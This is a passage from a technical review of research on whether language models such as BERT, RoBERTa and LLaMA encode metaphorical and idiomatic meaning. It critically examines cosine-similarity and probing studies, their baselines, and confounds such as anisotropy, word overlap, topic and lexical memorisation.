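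For whole sentences, the cosine with the figurative landmarks was significantly higher in layers 9 to 11 of the smaller model and 11 to 22 of the larger one. The differences are small, with averages of 0.836 and 0.827 in layer 10 of the smaller model. Anisotropy may have shrunk this gap, but without a baseline from unrelated words we can't tell by how much. The accuracy is also modest. The best of 13 layers got 61 out of 100 right, which is about two standard errors above chance. Neighbouring layers gave similar results, but they are not independent confirmations because each layer starts from the output of the one before.

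A sentence vector could also be closer to the figurative landmarks without any change in the vector for "nodded", because "wind" is already related to "movement" and "sway". Adding up static GloVe vectors for the same words partly controls for this and gets only 47%, so the other words probably don't explain all of BERT's advantage.

The metaphorical word itself never leaned significantly towards its figurative sense, and in the first layers it leaned significantly towards the literal one. Context does seem to change the word's vector. In the smaller model, the share of vectors nearer the figurative landmarks rose from about 23% in layer 0, before any attention, to 49% in layer 11. The vectors may have gained figurative meaning or only lost some of their literal meaning, since vectors unrelated to either set of landmarks would be nearer the figurative ones about 50% of the time.

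Pedinotti and colleagues compared only the metaphors with the landmarks. It would help to compare the literal and nonsense sentences with them too. If "taste" were nearer the figurative landmarks in "taste victory" than in "taste ginger", context would be moving it toward the figurative meaning. If "wash" in "wash victory" moved as far from its literal landmarks as "taste" did from its own, any clash with the context might be enough to weaken the literal meaning.

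They also found that whole-sentence vectors in the early layers of the larger model did up to 10 points better on conventional metaphors than on novel ones, and that the gap disappeared near layer 20. They suggest this is because recovering a known sense differs from working out a new one. This is plausible, but with about 50 metaphors of each kind, a 10-point gap is about one standard error. In most layers of the smaller model, scores were higher for novel metaphors.

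### Distance between the two words of a phrase

Brglez and Vintar (2025), in *In search of semantic distance*, used cosines to compare the two words of a Slovene phrase with each other. They expected the words in "clouds of doubt" to be less alike than those in "clouds of methane". This comparison is closer to SPV than to MIP, since it measures how well a word fits its neighbour.

The tests first used 48 phrases from Brglez's *Dispersing the clouds of doubt* (2023), which pairs a literal and a metaphorical phrase for each of 24 words. They then used 1,329 metaphorical phrases from a Slovene metaphor corpus and a sample of as many literal ones. The models received the words separately, as a pair, in the phrase or in the full sentence. Each input began with the Slovene for "Example:" because earlier work had found that words at the start of an input get unusually similar vectors.

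On the larger set, metaphorical pairs generally had lower cosines than literal ones. Brglez and Vintar measured this difference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The better of two static fastText models reached 0.39 for adjective–noun phrases and 0.43 for noun–noun phrases. The best contextual models, ELMo and two Slovene versions of T5, did about as well, while the Slovene RoBERTa did worse, at 0.27 and 0.37. The contextual models therefore had no clear advantage over the static ones.

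With an effect size of 0.4, the cosines of literal and metaphorical phrases still overlap too much for cosine to reliably label individual phrases. If both sets of cosines follow normal distributions with equal variance, a random literal phrase has a higher cosine than a random metaphorical one about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The Slovene RoBERTa separated metaphorical from literal phrases best in its lowest layers, up to layer 2. In some upper layers the result reversed for adjective–noun phrases, so that the words in metaphorical phrases were more alike than those in literal ones. The 24-layer T5 kept the difference through almost all its layers, and its middle layers worked best for adjective–noun phrases. These results fit those of Pedinotti and colleagues even though the best layers differ, because a clash between basic meanings should be clearest before context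 has changed the vectors much, while a figurative interpretation needs that context.

Embeddings of isolated words also did fairly well. For adjective–noun phrases in the large T5, the best effect was 0.33 when the model processed each word separately and 0.38 when it processed the whole sentence. The isolated embeddings seem to hold useful basic meaning, or at least enough to show that the two words usually belong to different topics.

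Multilingual models showed no reliable difference between the two groups of phrases, but Brglez and Vintar tested them only on the 48 phrases. They treated the two groups of 24 as independent and required *p* < 0.01, so an effect had to reach about 0.78 to be significant. The fastText models had effects of about 1.0, probably because these phrases are unusually clear examples. The test would have detected a true effect of 0.4 only about one time in ten. One OpenAI embedding model reached *p* = 0.03, though a few low values are unsurprising among so many tests. The results suggest that multilingual models separate the phrases less well than Slovene models do, but they may still separate them to some degree.

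Brglez and Vintar think the likely cause is the way multilingual models split words. A vocabulary shared by many languages breaks Slovene words into smaller pieces, which may carry less meaning. A paired test on the same 48 phrases, or on the larger set, would give a better estimate of how much these models lose.

### Collocations, capitals and labelling errors

When Brglez and Vintar inspected the phrases with the highest and lowest cosines, they found several influences on the scores besides meaning, most clearly how often the two words occur together (collocation). Of the 69 highest-cosine metaphorical phrases they examined, 58 were on a list of common Slovene collocations. In the best fastText model, the metaphorical phrases with the highest cosines included "victims of violence" and "achieving a goal", and those with the lowest included "mountain of data" and "hunt for potential listeners".

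Cosines between the two words therefore tend to miss conventional metaphors, as SPV does. Brglez and Vintar suggest that cosine may be more useful for measuring how conventional a metaphor is than for detecting one.

Phrases also tended to have low cosines when they contained capital letters or foreign words, or when their two words were far apart. These features could create a false difference if they are more common in one group of phrases. Using the same word in both phrases of a pair partly reduces this risk in the 48-phrase set, but the literal phrases in the larger set are a random sample. Brglez and Vintar also cite research finding that word frequency strongly affects cosines, but they did not match the larger set for frequency.

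Labelling errors, by contrast, probably make the effect look smaller than it is. Among the literal phrases with the lowest cosines, Brglez and Vintar found 30 that could be metaphors, such as "loyal to the film". One person had annotated the corpus. When a linguist relabelled 4,416 tokens, the two sets of labels agreed with a kappa of only 0.62.

### Compounds, synonyms and word-by-word substitutes

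Idiomatic compounds allow a more direct test of meaning, because we can replace the whole compound with a synonym or replace each word separately. *Probing for idiomaticity in vector space models* (Garcia, Vieira and colleagues, 2021) tests both replacements on 280 English and 180 Portuguese compounds. People had rated how literally each word contributes to the compound's meaning, from 0 (fully idiomatic) to 5 (fully literal).

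Each compound appeared in three natural sentences and in a neutral one, such as "This is an eager beaver". The models were GloVe, ELMo and three multilingual relatives of BERT. For BERT and its relatives, Garcia and colleagues averaged the vectors of the compound's tokens over the last four layers. The table gives the cosines for five compounds in natural sentences:

| Compound | Synonym | Word-by-word substitute | BERT: synonym / substitute | GloVe: synonym / substitute |
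|---|---|---|---|---|
| field work | research | area activity | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.54 |
| ghost town | abandoned town | spectre city | 0.95 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.66 |
| close call | scary situation | near claim | 0.83 / 0.86 | 0.52 / 0.61 |
| eager beaver | hard worker | restless rodent | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.43 / 0.49 |
| wet blanket | loser | damp cloak | 0.77 / 0.91 | 0.21 / 0.69 |

If a vector for "eager beaver" captured the idiomatic meaning, it should be closer to the vector for "hard worker" than to the one for "restless rodent". In BERT it is closer to "restless rodent", and BERT and GloVe rank the comparison phrases in the same order for all five compounds. BERT's similarity scores are all higher than GloVe's, but anisotropy could explain that.

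Across the full set, in natural English sentences, the cosine similarity between BERT's embeddings of a compound and its synonym had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the compound's literalness rating. Garcia and colleagues expected no correlation, since a synonym should fit an idiomatic compound as well as a literal one. The correlation was 0.62 for GloVe, whose embeddings don't depend on the sentence, so BERT's use of context did not remove the disadvantage of idiomatic compounds.

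Some of that correlation may come from the synonyms. "Loser" is a poor synonym for "wet blanket", which means someone who spoils other people's fun, so a good model should not give the pair a very high cosine. Shared words also matter, since 47 of the 50 English compounds most similar to their synonyms shared a word or part of a word with them, as in "ghost town" and "abandoned town". But poor synonyms do not explain the high cosine for "damp cloak" or the 0.94 for "blanket" alone.

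Word overlap had an even stronger effect on whole sentences. The natural English sentences averaged about 23 words, so most of each sentence stayed the same after a substitution. Sentence length correlated with the cosine at between 0.47 and 0.89, depending on the model and the substitution. Garcia and colleagues therefore also compared the vectors of the compounds alone.

### The compound in a sentence and alone

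Garcia and colleagues also compared each compound's vector in a sentence with its vector in isolation. MelBERT makes the same comparison, but here the model was frozen. BERT's cosines between the two vectors were mostly around 0.8 or higher, and in English they did not correlate significantly with the literalness ratings. Idiomatic compounds did not move further from their isolated vectors than literal ones did. The literal compound "engine room" changed most between natural and neutral sentences, with a cosine to its isolated vector of 0.68 in the natural sentences and 0.89 in the neutral one.

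This result is not strong evidence against the comparison in MelBERT. "Eager beaver" nearly always has its idiomatic meaning, so a model that knows the phrase could represent that meaning without a sentence, and adding context would change little. "Bad apple" is a better test because it can also mean a rotten fruit. Its cosine differed by only 0.06 between natural sentences with the idiomatic meaning and the neutral sentence, while the difference for "melting pot" was 0.16. But we don't know which meaning BERT gives "bad apple" without a sentence, so this small difference is hard to interpret.

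How the compound's vector is built also matters, because averaging the vectors for "wet" and "blanket" favours substitutes that resemble the separate words. To avoid this, Garcia and colleagues learned a single vector for each compound from up to 500 contexts and added these vectors to BERT. The unwanted correlation for synonyms fell from 0.67 to 0.30. For word-by-word substitutes, which should fit literal compounds better, the correlation rose from 0.21 to 0.39. The method needed extra training but no idiom labels. Part of the earlier failure therefore seems to come from averaging the word vectors.

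### Larger models and a correction for anisotropy

He, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, repeated these tests with more models, including LLaMA2 13B, a decoder with 13 billion parameters, and an OpenAI embedding model. They also replaced each compound with five random two-word expressions of similar frequency, such as "supermarket city" for "police car". The resulting cosines give a baseline that takes both anisotropy and frequency into account:

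scaled similarity = (cosine with the substitute − cosine with random expressions) / (1 − cosine with random expressions)

In the simplified case above, random expressions have a cosine of *a*, and the formula recovers cos(*u*, *v*) exactly.

Scaling changes the results for the English version of BERT. The more idiomatic a compound was, the more it resembled even random expressions (a correlation of −0.58 between cosine and literalness in natural sentences). This raised the raw cosines of idiomatic compounds with everything, including their synonyms, and partly hid how much less they resembled their synonyms than literal compounds did. Scaling raised the correlation between literalness and similarity to synonyms from 0.39 to 0.63. For word-by-word substitutes, the correlation rose from −0.40, the opposite of what He and colleagues expected, to 0.19.

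With these controls, the models still did not place compounds closer to their synonyms than to the word-by-word substitutes. The average difference between the two cosines was close to zero for every model and lowest for idiomatic compounds. Removing the compounds that share words with their synonyms did not change this, so word overlap is not the whole explanation.

LLaMA2 shows some signs of improvement. Its scaled similarity to synonyms correlated with literalness at 0.38, compared with 0.67 for multilingual BERT, so idiomatic compounds were at less of a disadvantage. But noisier vectors would also lower the correlation, and He and colleagues conclude that no model was clearly better than the others.

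LLaMA2 is a decoder, so it also can't use clues that come after the compound, as in "Give your grey matter the workout that it needs". This may partly explain why natural sentences gave it no real advantage over neutral ones, but it does not explain the same result in BERT.

The OpenAI model provides only one vector per input, so He and colleagues tested it on whole sentences. It was the only model with the expected positive correlation in both languages and both kinds of sentence, for replacements with a single component word and with word-by-word substitutes. Most of these correlations were weak, from 0.11 to 0.51, and the model still favoured literal compounds on the synonym test. This model and LLaMA2 are old by the standards of late 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

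He and colleagues note that a few entries of a vector can be so large that they dominate every cosine, a problem their measures do not solve. Subtracting a baseline does not remove these entries, and a difference in meaning spread over the other entries could still be hard to see.

### Idioms and their literal paraphrases

*How Are Idioms Processed Inside Transformer Language Models?* (2023) reports more positive results for 838 English idioms. It compares sentences such as "I'm feeling under the weather today" with paraphrases such as "I'm feeling unwell today" in BERT, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller, 6-layer version of BERT. The baseline is the cosine similarity between the idiomatic sentence and a random paraphrase from the same dataset.

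The correct paraphrase had a higher average cosine than the random one in every layer of all three models. A second measure ranked the correct paraphrase among all the paraphrases. This largely cancels out the effect of anisotropy, because every candidate comes from the same layer. The correct paraphrase ranked highest in layer 10 of BERT, layer 9 of multilingual BERT and layer 5 of DistilBERT. These are upper layers, as in the whole-sentence results of Pedinotti and colleagues.

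Word overlap is a serious problem for this test. The study joined the token vectors of each sentence end to end and padded the shorter sentence, so the cosine compares tokens in the same positions. In the example, the idiomatic sentence and its correct paraphrase both begin with "I'm feeling", which a random paraphrase is unlikely to do. The correct paraphrase would therefore probably score higher even if the embeddings captured nothing of the idiom's meaning. "I'm feeling hungry today" would be a better control, because it shares as many words with the idiomatic sentence as the correct paraphrase does.

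The study's word-level test avoids this problem by comparing "weather" in the idiom with "weather" in a literal sentence, so word frequency can't explain a difference. The baseline is the cosine between two literal uses. The cosine between idiomatic and literal uses was lower than this baseline in every layer of all three models, and the difference became more significant in deeper layers.

This is good evidence that frozen vectors distinguish idiomatic from literal uses, but not that they represent what the idiom means. Two literal sentences about the weather share a topic, while "under the weather" occurs in sentences about health, and any change of topic or sense might lower the cosine similarity in the same way. To test for the idiomatic meaning, we could compare the vector for "weather" with those for words such as "illness" and "rain", and see whether it moves closer to "illness" in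 the idiom.

The study also found that other tokens give less attention to a word in an idiom than to the same word in a literal sentence, and took this as support for the theory that idioms act as single units. But each token's attention weights sum to 1, so the average weight in a sentence of *n* tokens is 1/*n*. If the idiomatic sentences were longer, that alone would reduce the attention their words receive, and the study reports no control for length.

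## Layer-by-layer probes of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA

A probe can find differences that cosine similarity misses, because it learns from labelled examples which parts of a vector to use. But it can also learn patterns from those examples that the language model never learned, such as which words the annotators usually marked.

Aghazadeh and colleagues probed frozen base-size versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. ELECTRA is an encoder trained to spot words that another network has swapped in. They used edge probing, which measures accuracy, and description-length probing, which also reflects how hard the labels were to learn.

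### Edge probing

Ian Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing in 2019 for tasks such as tagging parts of speech. For metaphor, a probe handles "won" in "We won the argument" as follows:

1. The frozen model reads the whole sentence and produces a vector for "won" at every layer.
2. The probe shrinks these vectors to 256 numbers each and pools them across the layers. If the marked expression has several words, it pools across those too.
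3. A small classifier labels the result metaphorical or literal.

The probe never receives the vector for "argument". Any information it has about the rest of the sentence must come from the vectors for "won", where the model's attention has put it.

A probe may reach high accuracy even if the model has learned little about metaphor. The vectors for "won" identify the word, so a probe can learn from the labels that "won" is usually metaphorical. One way to measure this effect is to train the same probe on vectors from a model with the same architecture but random weights. Such a model gives different words different vectors but has learned nothing about language.

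Another check is the control task proposed by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, which gives each word a random label that stays the same in every sentence. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) used ELMo vectors to compare real part-of-speech tags with random ones. On the lowest layer, the probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. By accuracy alone, the vectors would seem to encode the random tags better than the real ones.

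### Description length and compression

Voita and Titov measure the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. If sender and receiver share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5, 0.15 bits at 0.9 and 3.3 bits at 0.1, so confident mistakes add many bits.

The receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the two train one as they go. In this "online" code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at the full price of log₂ *K* bits each, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides train a probe on those labels and use it to encode the next 0.1%. They then retrain on everything sent so far, roughly doubling the data each time, until the last probe has trained on half the labels and encodes the other half. The total number of bits is the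 description length, MDL, and

compression = *N* · log₂(*K*) / MDL

where *N* is the number of labels. A compression of 1 means that the vectors saved nothing.

The English LCC training set, for example, has 28,096 labels, half of them metaphorical. Because each label has two possible values, sending them all without a probe takes 28,096 bits. ELECTRA's best layer reaches a compression of 2.05, which shortens the code to 28,096 / 2.05 ≈ 13,700 bits, or about 0.49 bits per label.

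Description length is shorter when a probe learns quickly from the vectors. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took about 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real tags. The random tags depend only on the word, yet they still had a compression of about 17, partly because some tags are more frequent than others. A compression above 1 therefore doesn't show that a vector reflects the sentence, so compression needs a baseline, just as accuracy does.

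### Pretrained models and a random baseline

Aghazadeh and colleagues split each balanced dataset into 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. VUA POS contains nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from the VU Amsterdam corpus. Each cell below gives the edge probe's accuracy, averaged over three runs, followed by the compression at the best single layer.

| Dataset | Training / test labels | Random BERT | BERT | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
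|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (English) | 28,096 / 8,028 | 74.9%; 1.05 | 88.3%; 1.85 (layer 6) | 88.1%; 1.96 (layer 5) | 89.3%; 2.05 (layer 5) |
| VUA POS | 21,036 / 6,010 | 65.9%; 1.03 | 80.3%; 1.43 (layer 5) | 81.7%; 1.48 (layer 6) | 83.0%; 1.51 (layer 4) |
| VUA Verbs | 9,176 / 2,622 | 66.0%; 1.04 | 78.3%; 1.28 (layer 9) | 78.9%; 1.34 (layer 5) | 80.0%; 1.31 (layer 4) |
| TroFi | 3,838 / 1,096 | 67.3%; 1.01 | 68.6%; 1.07 (layer 4) | 68.5%; 1.09 (layer 6) | 68.1%; 1.08 (layer 3) |

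On LCC and the two VUA sets, the pretrained models beat the random one by 12 to 17 points. On TroFi they beat it by about one point, less than the 1.4-point standard error of a single accuracy on 1,096 examples. TroFi has only 51 verbs, so a probe can get most of its score by learning how often each verb is nonliteral.

The random model's accuracy on LCC is surprisingly high at 75%, but its compression is only 1.05. A probe that was right 75% of the time and always gave its answer a probability of 0.75 would need 0.81 bits per label, a compression of 1.23. The measured compression is lower, which suggests that the probe needed most of the data to become that accurate, as we would expect if it was learning labels word by word. The same calculation for ELECTRA's 89.3% accuracy gives 2.04, almost exactly the measured compression, so its probe seems to have become accurate much earlier. The comparison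 is rough because accuracy comes from all the layers together and compression from a single layer.

These results are good evidence that pretraining makes metaphor easier to detect, but some of the gain may not come from context. Pretraining also places related words near each other, so a probe that has learned a label for "fight" can apply it to "battle", which it can't do with a random model. A baseline using pretrained static embeddings would separate this word knowledge from the effect of the sentence. The layer results suggest that context matters, because compression mostly rises over the first three to six layers, as attention mixes in the rest of the sentence.

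### Why metaphor is easiest to read in the early and middle layers

After those first layers, compression mostly declines, although BERT does best at layer 9 on VUA Verbs, and RoBERTa's scores on VUA Verbs and TroFi rise again in the last layers. Most of the best layers are between 3 and 6, while earlier studies found that the best BERT layers for various other linguistic tasks were between 4 and 9.

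Aghazadeh and colleagues explain the early peak with the idea that a metaphor connects two domains. In "We won the argument", the source domain is WAR, the more concrete subject that "won" comes from, and the target domain is ARGUMENT, the subject under discussion. The source domain depends mainly on the word itself and the target domain on its context. If detecting a metaphor depends on the contrast between the two domains, it should be easiest in layers where the vector holds information about both.

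Aghazadeh and colleagues could test part of this with LCC because its annotators also recorded source and target domains. For example, a Spanish phrase about being stuck in public debt has the source BARRIER and the target DEBT. They trained description-length probes on the English data to predict each domain. Source domains were easiest to extract from layers 2 to 6, while information about target domains generally increased with depth. Metaphor is therefore easiest to detect in layers where the source domain is still clear and some information about the target domain is already present.

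This fits the explanation, but it does not show that the model computes a contrast. We would expect both domain curves anyway, since information about the word itself tends to fade as the vector takes in more context. A vector could encode both WAR and ARGUMENT without the model comparing them, and the probe could make the comparison itself. The probe might not use the domains at all, since source domains are usually more concrete than target domains and a difference in concreteness would often be enough.

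Training the metaphor probe on some combinations of domains and testing it on others would help show what it has learned. A probe that had learned only that war words are metaphorical in sentences about arguments would fail on, for example, war words in sentences about disease. Success would show that the probe uses a more general contrast, but it would not show whether the model or the probe computes that contrast.

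The cosine results also suggest that the probe does not need the figurative meaning. In Pedinotti and colleagues' landmark tests on a BERT of the same size, whole-sentence vectors came closest to the figurative meaning at layer 10, and the vector of the metaphorical word never leaned significantly towards it. The probe does best on LCC at layer 6, using only the vectors of the marked expression. The datasets differ, but a probe can probably detect a clash between word and context in earlier layers than those that represent the metaphor's meaning, if any do.

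Chakrabarti, Johnson-Leung and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Understanding of Metaphor Processing in Decoder-Only Language Models*, compared the same word in literal and metaphorical sentences, such as "The weight crushed the box" and "The news crushed her hopes". They found a difference at a similar relative depth in decoders from GPT-2 to a model with 20 billion parameters. Each layer changes the vector for "crushed", and they measured how far each change went along the average difference between metaphorical and literal uses. They then used wavelets, which split a signal into fast and slow variation, to describe how these changes develop from layer to layer.

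In the early to middle layers, metaphorical uses combined variation at more scales than literal ones. The effect also appeared in 200 pairs from the VU Amsterdam corpus. Simple and complex literal sentences did not differ in this way, so complexity doesn't seem to explain the effect. These results show that the models process metaphorical and literal uses differently, but we can't infer what a vector means from how it changes across layers.

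### Transfer between languages

A probe that has learned the habits of one dataset should do badly on another. Aghazadeh and colleagues first tested this across languages, training probes on one LCC language and testing them on the others without further training. The vectors came from XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, and each training set had 12,238 examples. The table gives accuracy in percent:

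| Training language | English test | Spanish test | Farsi test | Russian test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85.1 | 79.4 | 75.7 | 83.9 |
| Spanish | 79.3 | 84.6 | 75.3 | 80.5 |
| Farsi | 77.6 | 76.7 | 81.0 | 76.6 |
| Russian | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.1 | 88.4 |

The probes lose between 4 and 12 points when the language changes, but all stay above 75%. A randomly initialised XLM-R reaches 65% to 68% within a language and only 50% to 53% across languages. Memorising labels for particular word forms therefore can't explain the transfer.

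Memorising labels for concepts might explain some of the transfer between languages. A multilingual model gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings, so a probe that learns to label English "tool" metaphorical may do the same for Spanish "instrumento". Aghazadeh and colleagues use this pair to show that languages share metaphors, but a probe could label both words metaphorical without using the rest of the sentence.

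The LCC datasets also cover similar subjects, which could make transfer easier. Russian and Spanish target domains have a divergence of 0.12, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.43 for Russian and English. Yet training on English gives a better score on Russian (83.9%) than training on Spanish (80.5%), so similar target domains are not the main reason for good transfer in this case. Source domains may matter more, since Russian's are slightly closer to English's than to Spanish's, and XLM-R's larger amount of English training text may also help.

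### Transfer between datasets

Changing the dataset did much more damage than changing the language. For this test, Aghazadeh and colleagues used BERT and cut every training set to 3,838 examples, the size of TroFi's. The figures are again accuracies in percent:

| Training data | LCC test | TroFi test | VUA POS test | VUA Verbs test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCC (English) | 84.3 | 59.5 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
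| TroFi | 62.0 | 68.7 | 55.3 | 54.6 |
| VUA POS | 70.4 | 55.4 | 76.9 | 72.6 |
| VUA Verbs | 70.4 | 59.7 | 71.6 | 75.2 |

Only the two VUA sets, which share a corpus and an annotation method, transfer well to each other. A probe trained on LCC scores 84.3% on LCC but about 60% on verbs from the VUA data. All the transfer scores are higher than those of a random BERT, but some only slightly. For example, a probe trained on TroFi and tested on VUA Verbs scores 54.6%, compared with 51.7% for the random BERT.

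To compare datasets fairly with languages, Aghazadeh and colleagues also trained XLM-R probes on 3,838 examples from each source and tested them all on English LCC. Probes trained on English LCC scored 82.3%. Those trained on the Spanish, Farsi and Russian versions of LCC scored between 77% and 78%, while those trained on the English examples in VUA POS, VUA Verbs and TroFi scored 68.6%, 67.2% and 60.5%. So Farsi sentences annotated under the same guidelines were better training data than English sentences annotated under different ones.

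The datasets define metaphor differently, which is part of the problem. The VUA annotators marked "finds" as metaphorical in "He finds it hard to communicate with people", as MIPVU's broad definition allows. LCC gives "suggests" a metaphoricity score of 0 in "the 2nd amendment suggests a level playing field". A probe trained on LCC could learn what LCC counts as a metaphor and still miss many of the weaker metaphors in VUA. The datasets also differ in sentence length, type of text and parts of speech.

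Another likely cause is shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the labels in only one dataset. With 3,838 training examples, the random BERT reaches 65.0% on TroFi when trained on TroFi itself, close to the pretrained model's 68.7%, but between 49% and 54% when trained on other datasets. The main shortcut in TroFi is probably the identity of the verb.

For LCC, word identity seems less important at this training size. The random BERT reaches only 54.9% even when it trains and tests on LCC, so labels learned word by word can't explain a loss of 14 points or more. But a probe on a pretrained model can use subtler shortcuts, such as recognising a sentence's topic. English LCC has many sentences about guns and gun control, including "Lawful gun ownership is not a disease". A probe might learn that words for illness are metaphorical in such sentences, which would help little on the VUA data.

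We can't determine from the transfer scores alone how much of the loss comes from differing definitions and how much from shortcuts. Annotators could test this by relabeling a sample of LCC with MIPVU. If a probe trained on VUA did much better on the new labels than on the originals, the definitions would be the main cause of the loss.

### When the information appears during pretraining

In *Learning Trajectories of Figurative Language for Pre-Trained Language Models*, Arici, Putelli and colleagues (2025) studied when a model acquires this information. They probed copies of seven Pythia models that the developers had saved throughout training on about 300 billion tokens. The models are decoders with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For metaphor, the researchers used 1,600 LCC sentences, roughly half of them metaphorical. They gave the probe the average vector of each sentence instead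 of the vector at the target word.

Most of the improvement came early. For the models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the compression at the best layer was 1.57 after 4% of training, and 1.60 and 1.61 at the end. Arici and colleagues also trained two small models from scratch, either on Project Gutenberg books, which are more literary, or on Wikipedia, and found no notable difference for metaphor.

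The study's compression figures are on a different scale from the earlier ones. Even a random model scored 1.46 on detecting redundant phrases, another of the study's tasks. This is probably because the study measured the probe's errors with natural logarithms and the uncompressed length of the labels with base-2 logarithms, which would give pure guessing a score of 1 / ln 2 ≈ 1.44. If so, a score of 1.61 corresponds to a compression of only about 1.12.

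The same correction would put BERT and RoBERTa at about 1.09 and 1.11, far below the 1.85 and 1.96 that Aghazadeh and colleagues found on LCC. Arici and colleagues saw no improvement when they doubled or quadrupled the training data for metaphor, so the smaller dataset may not explain the gap. Averaging over the sentence may be a bigger problem because it dilutes the vector of the one metaphorical word. They saw no visible difference when they used only the marked expression, but they tested this in a decoder, where the expression's vectors can't reflect later words. BERT can use later words, so averaging could still explain much of its gap.

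The best layer for metaphor was 9 of 12 in the 160-million-parameter model, 15 of 24 in the 410-million model, 11 of 24 in the 1.4-billion model, and 17 of 32 in the largest. Relative to the number of layers, these are deeper than most of the peaks in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Decoders could differ from encoders in this respect, but averaging whole sentences might also shift the peak. The choice of layer often made little difference, with the best layer beating the last by 2% to 5% in the three largest models.

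A poor score at one layer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information. In the model with 160 million parameters, the last-layer score for metaphor fell from 1.58 halfway through training to 1.41 at the end, slightly worse than guessing on this scale. The score at its best layer stayed at about 1.57. Anyone looking only at the last layer would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the information that distinguishes metaphorical from literal sentences.

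### Topic as a confound in idiom probes

Literal and figurative uses often occur in texts about different topics. Literal trumpet-blowing probably appears in texts about music or angels, while the idiom "blow your own trumpet" appears in texts about work or sport. A probe can use such differences to distinguish the two uses without any information about the idiom's meaning.

In *Topic aware probing*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024) tested this with 2,566 sentences, each containing one of 53 English expressions, such as "blow" with "trumpet". The expression was idiomatic in 2,016 sentences and literal in 550. They sorted the sentences into topics by the words that tend to occur together, trained a probe on one topic, and tested it on new sentences from the same topic and from other topics. They repeated this with 5 to 50 topics.

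The scores below give the chance that the probe ranks a random idiomatic sentence above a random literal one, so guessing gives 0.5:

| Average sentence vector | Same topic | Other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.505 | 0.497 |
| GloVe | 0.775 | 0.657 |
| BERT, lowest layer | 0.790 | 0.692 |
| BERT, best layer | 0.861 | 0.771 |
| RoBERTa, best layer | 0.893 | 0.788 |

Every model lost about 9 to 13 points when the topic changed, whichever layer the probe used. The loss was at most 2.6 points on a comparison task, which was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. GloVe, which has no information about word order, also did well on idioms. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher conclude that BERT and RoBERTa identify idioms mainly through topic.

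The results support a somewhat weaker conclusion. BERT's lead over GloVe is 0.086 on familiar topics and 0.114 on new ones, so what context adds to the vectors carries over well to new topics. Sentences with the same expression also tend to fall into the same few topics, so testing a probe on a new topic exposes it to more expressions that were rare or absent in its training data. Some of the loss may therefore come from unfamiliar expressions. Testing new topics and new expressions separately would show how much each contributes to the loss.

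A probe can also succeed because the two classes use different vocabulary. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs differentiate linguistic traits internally?*, compared 20 ordinary sentences, such as "the dog is outside", with 20 containing idioms, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe reached 97.5% accuracy in layers 12 to 16. In Gemma 3 1B, accuracy was highest at the input layer, at 85%, and fell to near chance at the end of the network.

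No attention has taken place at the input layer, so Gemma's 85% there must come from the words themselves. Llama's better score in later layers might reflect meaning, but it could also come from vocabulary, because the test has only 40 sentences and no literal uses of the same idioms. A layer-by-layer curve is informative only if the literal and figurative examples are otherwise similar.

### What a successful probe does not prove

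A successful probe supports only the weakest claim about capturing figurative meaning, that a classifier can tell figurative from literal use. Choosing between two labels gives at most one bit of information, which is far too little to specify what a metaphor means. The probe may also score well partly by memorizing each word's usual label, unless it is tested on words kept out of the training data.

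A model may not use the information that a probe finds. *The Geometry of Metaphor* (Li, Andersen and Lewis, 2026) found that shifting Llama 3.1 8B's vectors along the direction a logistic-regression probe had learned barely affected the model's answers about metaphor. Shifting them along the difference between the average metaphorical and literal vectors had a much larger effect.

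## Verbs withheld from training: the word against its context

A detector can score well by learning each word's usual label and ignoring the sentence, which researchers call lexical memorisation. *Construction Artifacts in Metaphor Identification Datasets* (Boisson, Espinosa-Anke and Camacho-Collados, 2023) traces the term to a 2015 study of word relations, in which classifiers learned that words such as "animal" often name a category and could then label a pair without considering the other word. The obvious check is to withhold some words from the labelled training data and test the detector on them.

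### Familiar words and conventional metaphors

Neidlein, Wiesenbach and Markert (2020), in *An analysis of language models for metaphor recognition*, examined how much the success of early BERT detectors depended on words seen often in training. They fine-tuned BERT on VUA-18 and sorted the test words by how often each had occurred in the training data. Their baseline labels a word metaphorical only if most of its uses in training were metaphorical.

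| Times in training data | Test words | Different words | F1, usual label | F1, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,847 | 2,807 | – | 53.5 |
| 1–10 | 7,631 | 3,349 | 49.4 | 70.3 |
| 11–50 | 6,895 | 833 | 55.6 | 79.5 |
| 51–100 | 2,805 | 86 | 66.7 | 85.7 |
| More than 100 | 27,997 | 125 | 60.0 | 86.0 |
| All | 50,175 | 7,200 | 53.2 | 77.5 |

More than half of the test set consists of 125 words, many of them prepositions, so these words strongly affect the overall score. On words absent from the training data, BERT's accuracy was 87.3%, less than a percentage point above the 86.4% it would get by labelling them all literal. It did find some of the metaphors, since its F1 was higher than the roughly 24 it would get by labelling all these words metaphorical.

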